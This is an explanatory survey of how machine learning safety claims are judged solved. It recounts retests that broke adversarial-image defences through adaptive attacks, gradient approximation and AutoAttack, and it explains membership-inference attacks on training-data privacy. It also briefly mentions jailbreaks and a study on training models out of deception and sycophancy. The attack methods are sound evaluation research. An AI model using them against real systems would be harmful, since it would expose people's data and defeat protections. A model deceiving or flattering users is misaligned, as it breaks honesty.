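# Weak and shifting success criteria in judging machine learning safety problems solved

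## What it takes to call a machine learning safety problem solved

Machine learning safety is the study of how to prevent systems that learn from data from causing harm, either because someone manipulates them or because they behave in ways their developers did not intend. Researchers divide it into separate problems, such as making image classifiers resist tampering or making chatbots refuse dangerous requests. Sometimes a researcher reports that one of these problems is solved or nearly solved, and the reliability of that claim depends on the test used to support it.

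In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a defence against adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for most people to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel them. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes, their classifier labelled about 48% of images correctly under a standard suite of attacks, more than the best dedicated method of the time. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence from its public code and reduced its accuracy to 14% using attacks fitted to it.

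The two figures differ because the two teams judged the same design by different success criteria. A success criterion is the test and threshold that a method must meet before a problem counts as solved. Neither team made up its figure, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan had claimed a step forward, not a solution.

### The parts of a success claim

Anyone who reports success on a safety problem has chosen an aim, a threat model, test data, a metric, a threshold, and who runs the test, whether or not they write these choices down.

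The aim is the property people want, stated in ordinary words. For example, a classifier should label pictures correctly even when someone has tampered with them, and a chatbot should not help with a bombing. Such aims are broader than anything a researcher can measure directly, so someone has to argue that the test tracks the aim. That argument must establish what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) takes its account of the idea from a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl and contrasts AI benchmarks with rulers and scales. A ruler measures length and needs no further justification, whereas a benchmark for mathematical ability or harmlessness stands in for something abstract that has no agreed unit.

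A threat model is a statement of what an attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute. An attacker with no limits, for example, could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. In the opening case the limit was 8/255, meaning the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 8 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Carlini and colleagues regard an attack that goes outside the stated threat model as useful research, but they don't call it a break, because nobody claimed the defence would stop it.

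The test data are the inputs on which the tester tries the method, and the metric turns the results into a number. For image classifiers, the usual metric is robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. Language models have no equally clear metric, so testers count refusals, search replies for keywords, or ask another model to judge them. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, point out that such numbers measure real-world harm only indirectly, so halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm. A benchmark can also give the same score every time and still leave out much of what it is supposed to cover, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes.

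The threshold is the part that people most often leave implicit. Yu and colleagues explain that in older branches of safety engineering, regulators and engineers express acceptable risk as a target probability of dangerous failure, which a system either meets or does not. Machine learning research more often uses the best published score as its bar, which is a reasonable way to measure progress but a poor way to decide whether a problem is solved. The classifier in the opening case set a record at the time with 48% robust accuracy, but it still gave the wrong answer on more than half of the images under attack.

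Who runs the test matters because the people who build a defence have an incentive to stop attacking it early. Carlini and colleagues ask that once authors finish a defence, they change their mindset completely and try as hard as they can to show that it fails, but not everyone does. A leading security conference accepted the Sabre defence even though its developers had tried no attack designed for it. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found that correcting one line of the developers' evaluation code removed all of Sabre's robustness. Outside testers also make mistakes. Fort found a bug in the first retest of his and Lakshminarayanan's defence that had let the attack exceed the permitted pixel changes.

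A more recent claim makes most of these parts explicit. In a 2026 post, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reports that AI agents working as automated researchers can train other models out of common failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The aim is to mitigate these failures reliably. The test data are safety benchmarks, and the metric is "safety headroom closed", the fraction of the gap between a model's starting score and a perfect score that the new method closes. Anthropic also checked the best method with a separate audit that probes a model over many turns of conversation, and tested it on a model 4.5 times larger. Both checks make the claim stronger than a benchmark score alone would. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and a perfect score reflects only what those benchmarks measure. Judging whether deception is solved still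 requires knowing how well the benchmarks cover it.

### Four ways a verdict goes wrong

Static tests are the most common source of trouble in the literature on attacks. A static test uses inputs fixed without regard to the method being tested, such as a published list of jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot past its safeguards). A developer can pass it by handling those prompts and little else. The attack suite in the opening case has a milder form of this problem. It computes new image changes for each classifier but uses the same procedure whatever the defence does.

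The attack method matters because attack programs usually follow the gradient, which shows which pixel changes would most increase the classifier's error. Some defences scramble the gradient without removing the images that fool the classifier, so the program fails to find them. Carlini and colleagues therefore want adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. They describe robustness as a negative goal, since claiming it means claiming that no attack works. Failed attacks support that claim only to the extent that someone designed them to succeed.

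Benchmark saturation is a different fault, in which top systems score near a benchmark's ceiling and can no longer be told apart. A full score may then only show that the questions have become too easy to reveal the remaining failures, but it is easily mistaken for a sign that the problem is solved. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of the tests that measure whether models decline harmful requests, notes that a saturated test may still measure weaker models well. Saturation depends on both the test and the systems being tested, so a benchmark that is informative about one generation of models can be nearly useless for the next.

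Averages can hide failures that matter. An average-case metric is a score averaged over all test cases, while a worst-case metric is a score set by the case, group or attack on which the system does worst. Carlini and colleagues give the arithmetic for a system that fails one time in a billion: a million random trials have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of turning up even one failure, so on almost every run the system looks identical to one that never fails. An attacker does not sample at random. For this reason the standard formula for robustness puts a maximum inside the average:

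$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')<\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\right]$$

Here *x* is an input, *y* is its correct label, and *x′* is an altered version of the input. *D* measures how far *x′* is from *x*, and *ε* is the largest difference the threat model allows. The loss *L* measures how wrong the model *f* is. The formula takes the loss under the most damaging permitted change to each input, then averages it across inputs.

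Robust accuracy is partly an average, so a model can score well overall and still nearly always fail on one class of images. Testers usually can't compute the worst case exactly, so they estimate it with the strongest attack they have. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound that a better attack can lower, and a weak attack makes the defence look stronger than it is.

The last kind of error occurs when people change the goal after partial progress, then compare judgments of success made under the old and new goals. For example, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recall in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that machine unlearning began as the narrow task of removing one training example from a model so thoroughly that nobody could distinguish the result from a model that had never seen the example. Exact solutions to that task exist. With large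 language models, the goal became removing whole subjects, such as knowledge useful for making bioweapons, often against attackers who can retrain the model. People who disagree about whether unlearning is solved may therefore both be right, because they may be judging different problems.

### Weak from the start, or moved

These errors come from two sources that call for different corrections. One is a lenient criterion, which a method can meet while the problem persists. A reader can find one by comparing the test with the aim as its authors stated it at the time. For example, a static list of prompts used to test whether a model "resists jailbreaks" was already lenient on the day of publication. Passing a lenient test does not prove that a method is bad, since a method that works would pass it too.

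The other source is criterion drift, a change over time in the success criterion or the problem statement that makes either one looser or stricter. To identify it, a reader needs two statements from different dates. The two verdicts may both have been correct when people gave them, and the mistake is treating them as answers to the same question. Saturation can look like drift, but it can occur without any change to the benchmark or its pass mark, because the models improve.

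When the criteria for success become more lenient, people can keep making a claim despite evidence against it. The Sabre paper said that its defence was about as robust to adaptive attacks as to weak ones, but according to Carlini, the researchers later told him that they meant it to withstand only the specific attacks in the paper. Someone who accepts this narrower claim can still call the defence a success, but a much smaller one.

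When success criteria gradually become stricter, a field can look stuck even though researchers have solved an easier version of the problem and moved on to a harder one, as with unlearning. This tightening is not a sign of bad faith. A young field that never raised its standards would be worrying, and Larry Laudan, a philosopher of science, observed in *Philosophy of Progress* that the methods of science themselves change over time.

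Some restatements make one part of the success criterion harder to meet and another part easier. A chatbot must withstand an attacker who can type anything, which is a far stricter requirement than withstanding limited pixel changes. Yet Rando and colleagues report that some researchers consider the new aim simpler, because certain outputs are wrong in every context and the model simply has to avoid ever producing them. In such cases it is better to say which part of the criterion changed than to argue about whether the whole problem got harder.

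### Why the record matters

The record of which safety problems people judge solved, partly solved or persistent is spread over papers, blog posts and commentary, and people put together their own versions of it. For example, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) lists models' compliance with their developers' written specifications among the things that are improving, and adversarial robustness among the challenges researchers have not fully solved.

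People consult this list to find out whether hard safety problems get solved when enough people work on them, which affects how much to invest and how worried to be. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that "risk is very elastic to how much people try". Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the problem of making AI systems do what people intend increasingly looks solvable, citing how recent models have turned out. A policy commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, *ai has been a race to the bottom towards alignment*, then cites Leike's post as a sign that the major laboratories are making progress, so its readers are at least two steps removed from any test.

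Whether a problem counts as solved depends on the criterion used. Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that alignment with people's intentions "is basically happening". *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as a document for Anthropic's staff, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned" but still calls alignment unsolved. The two seem to disagree less about how today's models behave than about what would count as solving alignment.

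These readers want to know a problem's effort-sensitivity, the degree to which more work on it raises the chance that it is really solved. This is hard to judge because the record only shows which problems somebody has marked as solved. Some of these are false successes, meaning they fail a stricter test of the same stated aim. A record with many false successes can make safety problems look more responsive to work than they are.

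The condition about the same aim prevents critics from turning any success into a false one by asking for more. A defence against small pixel changes becomes a false success if a better attack defeats it within the limits originally claimed for it. Defeating it by rotating the image doesn't count, because nobody claimed that it would withstand rotation.

Lenient tests are still reasonable, because researchers have to begin with something they can define and measure. Carlini and colleagues defend the pixel-change problem on those grounds, though they grant that it matches real threats poorly. A classifier that cannot withstand tiny changes will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker, but one that withstands them may still fail, because that attacker has other options. Rando and colleagues would like more such narrow problems in the study of language models, because they think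 a field that cannot solve these has little hope of solving the broad ones. It is a mistake, however, to record a broad problem as solved when only the narrow version has been.

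## Defences against altered images, attacked again after publication

Resistance to small pixel changes is a narrow problem with a long record of outside checks. Its threat model is exact, so a second team can attack a published defence on the terms its developers set. Several teams did this between 2017 and 2020 and found most of the published claims too strong. Some defences fell short of their claimed resistance by two or three percentage points, and others had almost none of it.

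### What robust accuracy measures

An image classifier takes in pixel values, computes a score for each class, and outputs the class with the highest score. An attacker can change thousands of pixel values at once, each by an amount too small to notice, and the combined effect can give a wrong class the highest score. Most of the retests used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, each 32 pixels square. The usual limit on the change to each pixel value is again 8/255, which some papers round to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers chose such small limits partly for convenience, since a change that small should never alter which class is correct.

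Robust accuracy has a compact formula:

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{x':\,D(x,x')\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}[f(x')=y]\right]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[f(x')=y]$ equals 1 when the model *f* gives the altered image *x′* its correct label *y*, and 0 otherwise. The minimum is therefore 1 if the model labels every permitted version of the image correctly, and 0 if it mislabels even one. The expectation averages these minimums over all images. The unaltered image is a permitted version, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, which is the accuracy on unaltered images.

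The worst version of an image is hard to find because there are so many to search. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, one for each of three colours at each pixel. If each value can stay the same or change by up to 8 steps in either direction, it has 17 options, and the number of permitted images has about 3,780 digits. Testers therefore run an attack, a program that searches for one harmful version of each image.

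Suppose an attack *A* turns image *x* into *A(x)* and stays within the limit. Since *A(x)* is only one of the permitted versions,

$$\mathbf{1}[f(A(x))=y]\;\ge\;\min_{x':\,D(x,x')\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}[f(x')=y]$$

Accuracy under an attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a weak attack can miss altered versions of an image that the model would misclassify. This bound holds for each image, and so for the average over images. An attack can overstate the model's errors only if a bug lets it change an image by more than the limit allows.

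A made-up test with ten images illustrates the size of the effect. The classifier labels unaltered images 1 to 9 correctly and gets image 10 wrong. For each of images 1 to 6, at least one permitted change would fool it.

| Attack | Images it newly fools | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 90% |
| Attack A | 1, 2 | 70% |
| Attack B | 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| A and B, taking the worse result for each image | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 50% |
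| Exhaustive search | 1 to 6 | 30% |

A developer who ran only attack A would report 70%, more than double the true figure of 30%, which nobody would know in a real test. Running both attacks and reporting the lower score gives 60%. Counting only the images that the defence gets right under both attacks gives 50%, which is closer to the truth and requires no further attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommends this image-by-image count for that reason.

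Researchers often give a measurement the name of the quantity it is meant to estimate. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), for example, describes robust accuracy as accuracy under a standard attack with a fixed number of steps. Read literally, that definition lets a defence become more robust by causing the attack to fail, even if every harmful image still exists. A later team with a better attack could not show that the original result was wrong, because it would be measuring something else.

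### Ten detectors and nine defences

By 2017 researchers had struggled for several years to make classifiers label altered images correctly, and some had turned to the apparently easier task of detecting and rejecting such images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested the ten methods from the first seven papers that proposed detectors against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Six of the ten worked much less well than people had believed, even against an attacker who did not know that a detector existed. Against an attacker who knew everything about the detector, five methods gave no added protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

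One of these detectors adds an extra class to the classifier and trains the classifier to put altered images there. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of altered images made by an attacker who was unaware of it. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack directly on the protected classifier and succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger on average (a distance of 2.26 from the original image, up from 2.05). So whether the detector appeared to work depended on whether the attacker knew about it. Carlini and Wagner had included the test with the unaware attacker only to show that some detectors failed even there. The 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues record that the two regretted making it possible for later researchers to cite that test as a respectable one.

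The detectors failed because their developers had tested them with attacks that were not designed to evade detection. The next retest covered defences that developers had tested much harder. Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the model. They found that seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients.

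To see why this misleads a test, it helps to know how the usual attack, projected gradient descent, works. The program follows the gradient by moving every pixel value a small step in the harmful direction. It then pulls back any value that has gone past the limit, and repeats:

$$x_{i+1}=\mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(f(x_i),y))\big)$$

Here *α* is the step size, *L* is again the loss, and Proj is the pulling back. The method is like climbing a hill in fog by feeling for the slope. It works well on smooth ground, but on a staircase with wide, flat treads the climber feels no slope and stops, although the stairs still go up. A defence obfuscates gradients when its design makes the slope absent or misleading.

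Athalye and colleagues found three ways in which this happens. Some defences include a step with no usable gradient. Others add randomness, so that a gradient computed from one random draw is wrong for the next. A third group passes the image through such a long chain of computations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows too large to use.

Thermometer encoding is an example of the first kind. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A slight change in brightness either leaves the row unchanged or flips a digit, which gives the attack no slope to follow. The developers knew this and designed their own attack for it. They also used adversarial training, which generates altered images during training and teaches the model to label them correctly. They reported 80% accuracy on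 CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.031.

Athalye and colleagues ran the classifier with the encoding in place, but computed the gradient with a smooth function of about the same shape instead of the encoding's step function. Accuracy fell from 80% to 30%. A classifier adversarially trained without the encoding kept 47% accuracy, so adding the encoding had made the classifier worse. The developers had trained it against their own weaker attack, so its training had not included the more harmful images.

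The developers' own results hinted at the problem. Images made to fool a different classifier lowered the defence's accuracy to 67%, yet the direct attack, with full access, left it at 80%. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it, and Athalye and colleagues list a result like this among several warning signs. Others are that a single-step attack beats one that takes many steps, that a looser limit on changes to the image doesn't make attacks more successful, and that an attacker with no limit sometimes fails. If random guessing finds harmful images where the gradient search finds none, the search is failing.

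The other two kinds of obfuscation also had workarounds. One defence randomly resized and padded each image before classification. Its developers' strongest attack left it with 32.8% accuracy, and they had dismissed an attack over all the random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws and reduced accuracy to 0%. PixelDefend, which first cleans up each image with a generative model, had a claimed accuracy of 46%. Its developers considered a direct attack impractical because the gradient vanished. Athalye and colleagues approximated the cleaning step and reduced accuracy to 9%.

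They defeated six of the seven defences completely, while the seventh, tested on MNIST, kept 55% accuracy. They could not reduce accuracy below what the remaining two papers claimed. One of these papers presented the adversarial training method of Madry and colleagues, and the other presented a variant of it. The variant's claimed accuracy was only 16% at about half the usual limit on image changes. Madry's method reached over 70% at the same limit. The variant's claim held up mainly because it was modest and its developers had used a strong attack to arrive at it.

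### When developers tested adaptively

These retests changed how people evaluated defences. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defence papers that included an attack designed for their own defence rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Newer defences still failed, which suggests that the lack of adaptive tests was not the only cause of the earlier failures.

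Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences published at leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of each to substantially below what its paper had claimed. At least two of the papers had no adaptive test. Most did, but those tests were not good enough. A common shortcut was to reuse an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without considering what the new one required.

The new attacks were usually simpler than the ones the developers had tried. One defence combined several models and four separate loss terms with a final check that rejected suspicious images. Its developers attacked all these parts at once and failed to break it. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that only one of the four terms had much influence on the answer. They attacked that term while imitating the scores of normal images to pass the final check, which reduced the defence's accuracy to 1%. For another defence,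 k-winners-take-all, they estimated the missing gradient from 20,000 small changes to the image, and accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%.

In a third case, the developers reported nearly 40% accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to half of the full brightness range. That figure should have raised suspicion by itself, because such an attacker can turn every photograph into the same grey square. With ten equally common classes, a classifier can label identical squares correctly at most 10% of the time. The defence's actual accuracy was 5% at the usual limit of 0.031 of the brightness range.

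Tramèr and colleagues asked the developers of every defence to check the results, and all but one team, which had not replied, agreed that the attacks worked. Tramèr and colleagues do not rule out that some version of the ideas behind the defences might still help, but supporters would need a strong adaptive test to show it.

Attackers have had similar success outside image classification. Some privacy defences have failed stricter tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reported success rates above 90% against most of twelve published defences for language models.

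### A standard attack, and a defence it could not measure

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. At about the same time, Croce and Hein (2020) took the opposite approach in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They had noticed that even developers who tried to follow the published guidelines could evaluate their defences poorly, because every attack had settings that needed tuning. They built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning, and proposed it as a minimum test for any new defence.

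Two of the four attacks are improved versions of projected gradient descent. Both begin with large steps and halve the step size when progress stalls, so testers no longer have to choose a step size, which they often got wrong. One tries to increase the usual loss and the other a new loss. When a classifier is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. On one CIFAR-10 model, accuracy was 79.67% under the attack with the usual loss and 41.16% under the attack with the new one. The third attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth ignores gradients and searches at random. AutoAttack counts an attack on an image as successful if any of the four succeeds, as in the combined row of the made-up example.

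Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components and got a lower score than the original paper in 48 cases. The drop was more than ten percentage points in 13 cases and more than thirty in eight. One MNIST model fell from 64.25% to zero. All nine configurations of randomised defences they tested also lost accuracy, seven of them by more than ten points. Some papers had measured their scores on only part of the test images, which may explain some of the smaller gaps.

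AutoAttack also tested k-winners-take-all, the defence that Tramèr and colleagues had reduced to 0.16% accuracy. Its four attacks, run separately, left 39.99%, 32.34%, 79.28% and 20.44% accuracy. The third figure is the model's accuracy on unaltered images, so that attack had no effect. Combined, the four attacks left 18.50%. The two teams may not have tested the same trained model, but the gap between 18.50% and 0.16% is large enough to support Tramèr and colleagues' point. The automatic test exposed most of the exaggeration in the reported score of 52.4% without any human insight, but an attack designed for the defence showed that almost no accuracy was left.

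AutoAttack then became the standard, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defences, uses it to rank models. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes how the leaderboard also lists each model's best known accuracy next to its AutoAttack score, so that results can be corrected when someone finds a stronger attack. But when a test stays the same for years, developers can fit their defences to it, deliberately or not.

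*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents such a case. The defences it examines add a "dummy" class for each real class, so a classifier for ten kinds of object has twenty classes. During training, the model learns to put a normal picture of a truck in the truck class and an altered one in the dummy truck class. In use, the system reads "dummy truck" as "truck", so the altered picture still gets the right answer.

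A standard attack tries to push the score of the true class, $z_y$, below the highest score of any other class:

$$z_y-\max_{i\ne y} z_i<0$$

The easiest way to do that is to raise the score of the paired dummy class, which the system then translates back into the correct label. With *K* real classes, and class *y* paired with dummy class *y+K*, a real success requires

$$\max(z_y,\,z_{y+K})-\max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+K\}} z_i<0$$

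Yu, Feng and colleagues wrote an attack that lowers both members of the pair. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best of these defences kept 58.61% accuracy under AutoAttack and 29.52% under the new attack. Accuracy for two other versions fell from 57.18% to 31.32% and from 50.18% to 39.83%. The new attack surpassed AutoAttack's result on the best defence after three steps, whereas AutoAttack takes 4,900, so extra computing does not explain the difference.

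Yu, Feng and colleagues write that such defences strategically exploit the standard test, AutoAttack. Intent can't be inferred from the numbers, and the paper that introduced dummy classes presented them as a way around the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The same outcome can arise without intent, because if many teams try many ideas and publish those that score well on AutoAttack, some of the published ideas will be ones that AutoAttack measures badly. AutoAttack is still a reliable way to show that a claimed score is too high, but a score it fails to lower is weaker evidence than it would have been in 2020, because the defences people now submit were developed after the test.

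### What has held up

Adversarial training has held up better in these retests than any other widely used approach, although its measured accuracy has fallen somewhat. Croce and Hein lowered the score of Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model from 47.04% to 44.04%, and the strongest models in their study nearly all used variations of the same method. The best of them scored 59.53%, down from a published 62.5%. It probably helps that developers run a strong attack during training and teach the model to resist the altered images it produces. The method has no separate trick that a better attack could bypass, so a later attack lowers the score only to the extent that it finds more damaging images.

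Scores have risen since then. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected the 98 CIFAR-10 models, published from 2018 to 2024, that RobustBench lists at the 8/255 limit. The most robust scores 75.28% on AutoAttack, 31 points above Madry and colleagues' model. This is real progress on a criterion that has stayed fixed, though the score is still an upper bound on robust accuracy.

It is also far from a solution. The same model labels 93.6% of untouched images correctly, and invisible changes lower its accuracy by another 18 points, so it gets about one image in four wrong under attack. The best ordinary classifier, trained without regard for attackers, labels 99.5% of untouched images correctly. Switching to the robust model therefore raises the error rate on normal images from 0.5% to 6.4%. According to Bunzel, papers on robustness rarely mention this loss of accuracy because they report a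 robust model's accuracy on untouched images without giving an ordinary model's for comparison. Part of the gap comes from differences in network design. When Bunzel compared robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the average gap was 7.6 points, compared with 12 points against the best ordinary model.

CIFAR-10 is also an easy case. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the average listed model labels 67% of untouched images correctly, compared with 96% for the best ordinary model, and its robust accuracy is 32%. On ImageNet, a collection of larger and more varied photographs, the average robust accuracy is 47%, but the attacker may make changes only half as large.

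Certified defences can prove mathematically that no change within the limit will alter the label of a given image. The share of test images for which the proof succeeds is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas an attack gives an upper bound. For one certified MNIST model, Croce and Hein report a proven minimum of 93.32% and an accuracy of 93.96% under their attacks, so the true value for those test images lies within a range of less than one point. The original paper had measured 96.38% with a weaker attack, which overstated robust accuracy even for this certified model.

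If the proof and the code are right, no later attack within the same limit can take that model below 93.32%. A proof of this kind is the only evidence discussed here that protects a claim against cleverer attackers. But a certificate covers only changes within its limit, and in 2020, as Croce and Hein note, certified methods could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could make relatively large changes.

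Some defences have been neither broken nor proved robust. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, attacked systems that compress and rebuild an image before classification, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes. On ImageNet at 8/255, one standard classifier kept 0.24% accuracy with ordinary JPEG compression and about 21% with each of two systems that fill in realistic detail as they rebuild the image. Räber and colleagues looked for signs of obfuscated gradients, found none, and suggest that realistic rebuilding may provide some inherent robustness.

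They may be right, but the attacks leave room for doubt. Unless otherwise stated, the attacks ran for ten steps, while Athalye and colleagues had used between 100 and 10,000. Croce and Hein point out that the number of steps is only a rough guide to an attack's strength, but ten is few. For one of the two surviving systems, the 21% also comes from a single type of attack. The figure is best read as an upper bound that could be well above the true figure, and people should have read the 80% for thermometer encoding the same way in 2018.

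### What the failure rate depends on

If a defence is claimed to have 50% robust accuracy and a later attack produces altered images, all within the limit, on which it scores 0.16%, the claim was false. Anyone can confirm this by running the classifier on those images. A failed attack is much less conclusive, because the defence may be sound or the attackers may have missed something.

The retests could be used to estimate how often claims of success in this field are false, but the estimate depends first on what counts as a failure. In Croce and Hein's study, 48 of 49 models scored below their published figures, so the failure rate is 98% if any shortfall counts. If only a loss of more than ten points counts, the rate is 27%. Madry and colleagues' model fails by the first standard but is a durable result by the second. The second standard seems closer to what people want to know, but the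 ten-point threshold is arbitrary.

The failure rate also depends on which defences are counted. The nine papers in the 2018 study came from a single conference, and Athalye and colleagues left out two defences that came with proofs and one that claimed robustness only against attackers without access to the model. Seven of the nine defences failed, or 78%. Counting the two with proofs as successes would lower the rate to seven of eleven, or 64%. One of the seven was a method for detecting altered images, which its developers said they had not intended as a defence.

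Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, and when two papers shared an idea or seemed likely to fail in the same way, they took only one. They say they reported every defence they initially selected, so they left out none that withstood their attacks. But this method gives each unusual idea the same weight as adversarial training, which has far more variants and has held up better. They broke all thirteen, which is strong evidence about novel defences that had passed peer review and an adaptive test, but weaker evidence about the typical entry on RobustBench.

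Croce and Hein's sample may instead look better than the field as a whole, because some developers did not answer their requests or could not supply a model, and people with a weak defence have less reason to share it. Publication bias also affects all of this work. Teams that fail to break a defence usually have no result to publish, unlike teams that succeed, so some successful defences have probably passed tests that nobody wrote up. None of these studies drew a random sample of published defences, which an estimate for the whole field would need.

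## Average scores and the worst case

Most of the image defences failed because someone attacked them harder. A claim can also fail when the attack stays the same but the tester counts its successes differently. In one experiment on the privacy of training data, an attack identified about 4% of the training images when researchers pooled the results. When they looked at the most exposed image separately, the same attack on the same models identified it 99.9% of the time.

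### Telling who was in the training data

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. This can do harm by itself. If a hospital trains a model on patients with one disease, anyone who learns that your record was in the data also learns your diagnosis. Researchers also use membership inference as a general test for leaks because it is simple and attacks that extract whole records build on it.

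*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes membership inference as a game. A tester trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training data (a member) or a fresh one (a non-member). The attacker queries the model and guesses which it is. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attacker calls members, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that the attacker calls members. Random guessing makes the two rates equal.

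An attacker can always find more members by guessing "member" more freely, so a true-positive rate means little without the false-positive rate. Suppose a test has 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. With a true-positive rate of 4% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attacker names 40 members and one non-member, so 40 of the 41 people named are members.

Many earlier papers reported only the attacker's overall accuracy. Carlini and colleagues use two imaginary attacks to show what this measure leaves out. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random for the rest, so its accuracy is 0.001 × 100% + 0.999 × 50% = 50.05%. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about everybody. Their accuracy is the same, but A completely exposes one person in a thousand, while B is practically useless.

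Real attacks differ in the same way. The simplest one guesses that a record is a member if the model's loss on it is low. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, it was right about 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images it rated most likely to be members. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found no members. It was good at identifying non-members, which poses little threat to privacy. Another attack had a lower accuracy, 53.5%, but found 2.2% of members at the same false-positive rate.

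Carlini and colleagues then built a stronger attack, LiRA, which accounts for some images being easy to classify whether or not the model was trained on them. The attacker trains many copies of the model, half with the target record and half without, and fits a bell curve to the confidence scores of each half. The attacker then checks which curve better fits the real model's confidence. LiRA found 8.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), researchers still widely regard it as the best attack that uses only the model's outputs when the false-positive rate must be very low.

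### One person's privacy and everybody's

The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is a better measure than accuracy, but researchers usually pool it over all records, which makes it another average. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) measured the effect of this pooling. They used 20,000 undefended CIFAR-10 models, each trained on a random half of the 50,000 training images, and ran LiRA on nearly all of them.

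The pooled figure measures the attack's success on one model at a time, with a single threshold for all images, set so that the attack wrongly labels at most 0.1% of non-members as members. On average, the attack identified about 4% of members. The per-record figure measures the attack's success on one image at a time, by comparing models trained on that image with models that were not. Each image has its own threshold, set so that the attack wrongly labels it a member in at most 0.1% of the models not trained on it. The attack correctly identified the most vulnerable image as a member in about 99.9% of the models trained on it.

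Each of the 50,000 estimates draws on almost 20,000 models, so the highest is unlikely to be a fluke caused by noise. The most vulnerable images were mostly mislabelled or odd, such as people labelled "truck" or a boat on land. A model can't infer such labels from similar pictures, so it has to memorise them, and the attack detects memorisation.

Both figures are correct. A company can use the 4% figure to estimate how many of its customers an attacker could identify, but the 99.9% figure means that an attacker could almost certainly identify one particular customer.

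Pooling also lets a developer improve the score without protecting anyone who was exposed. Aerni and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately absurd scheme called "name and shame", which announces whether one chosen person is in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else. Here is a made-up version that exposes ten people:

| People in the training data | People fully exposed | Pooled true-positive rate, with no false positives |
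|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.01% |

Adding safe records makes the scheme look a hundred times more private, although the same ten people are exposed. For the original scheme with one victim, any attack satisfies

$$\mathrm{TPR}\le \mathrm{FPR}+\frac{1}{|D|}$$

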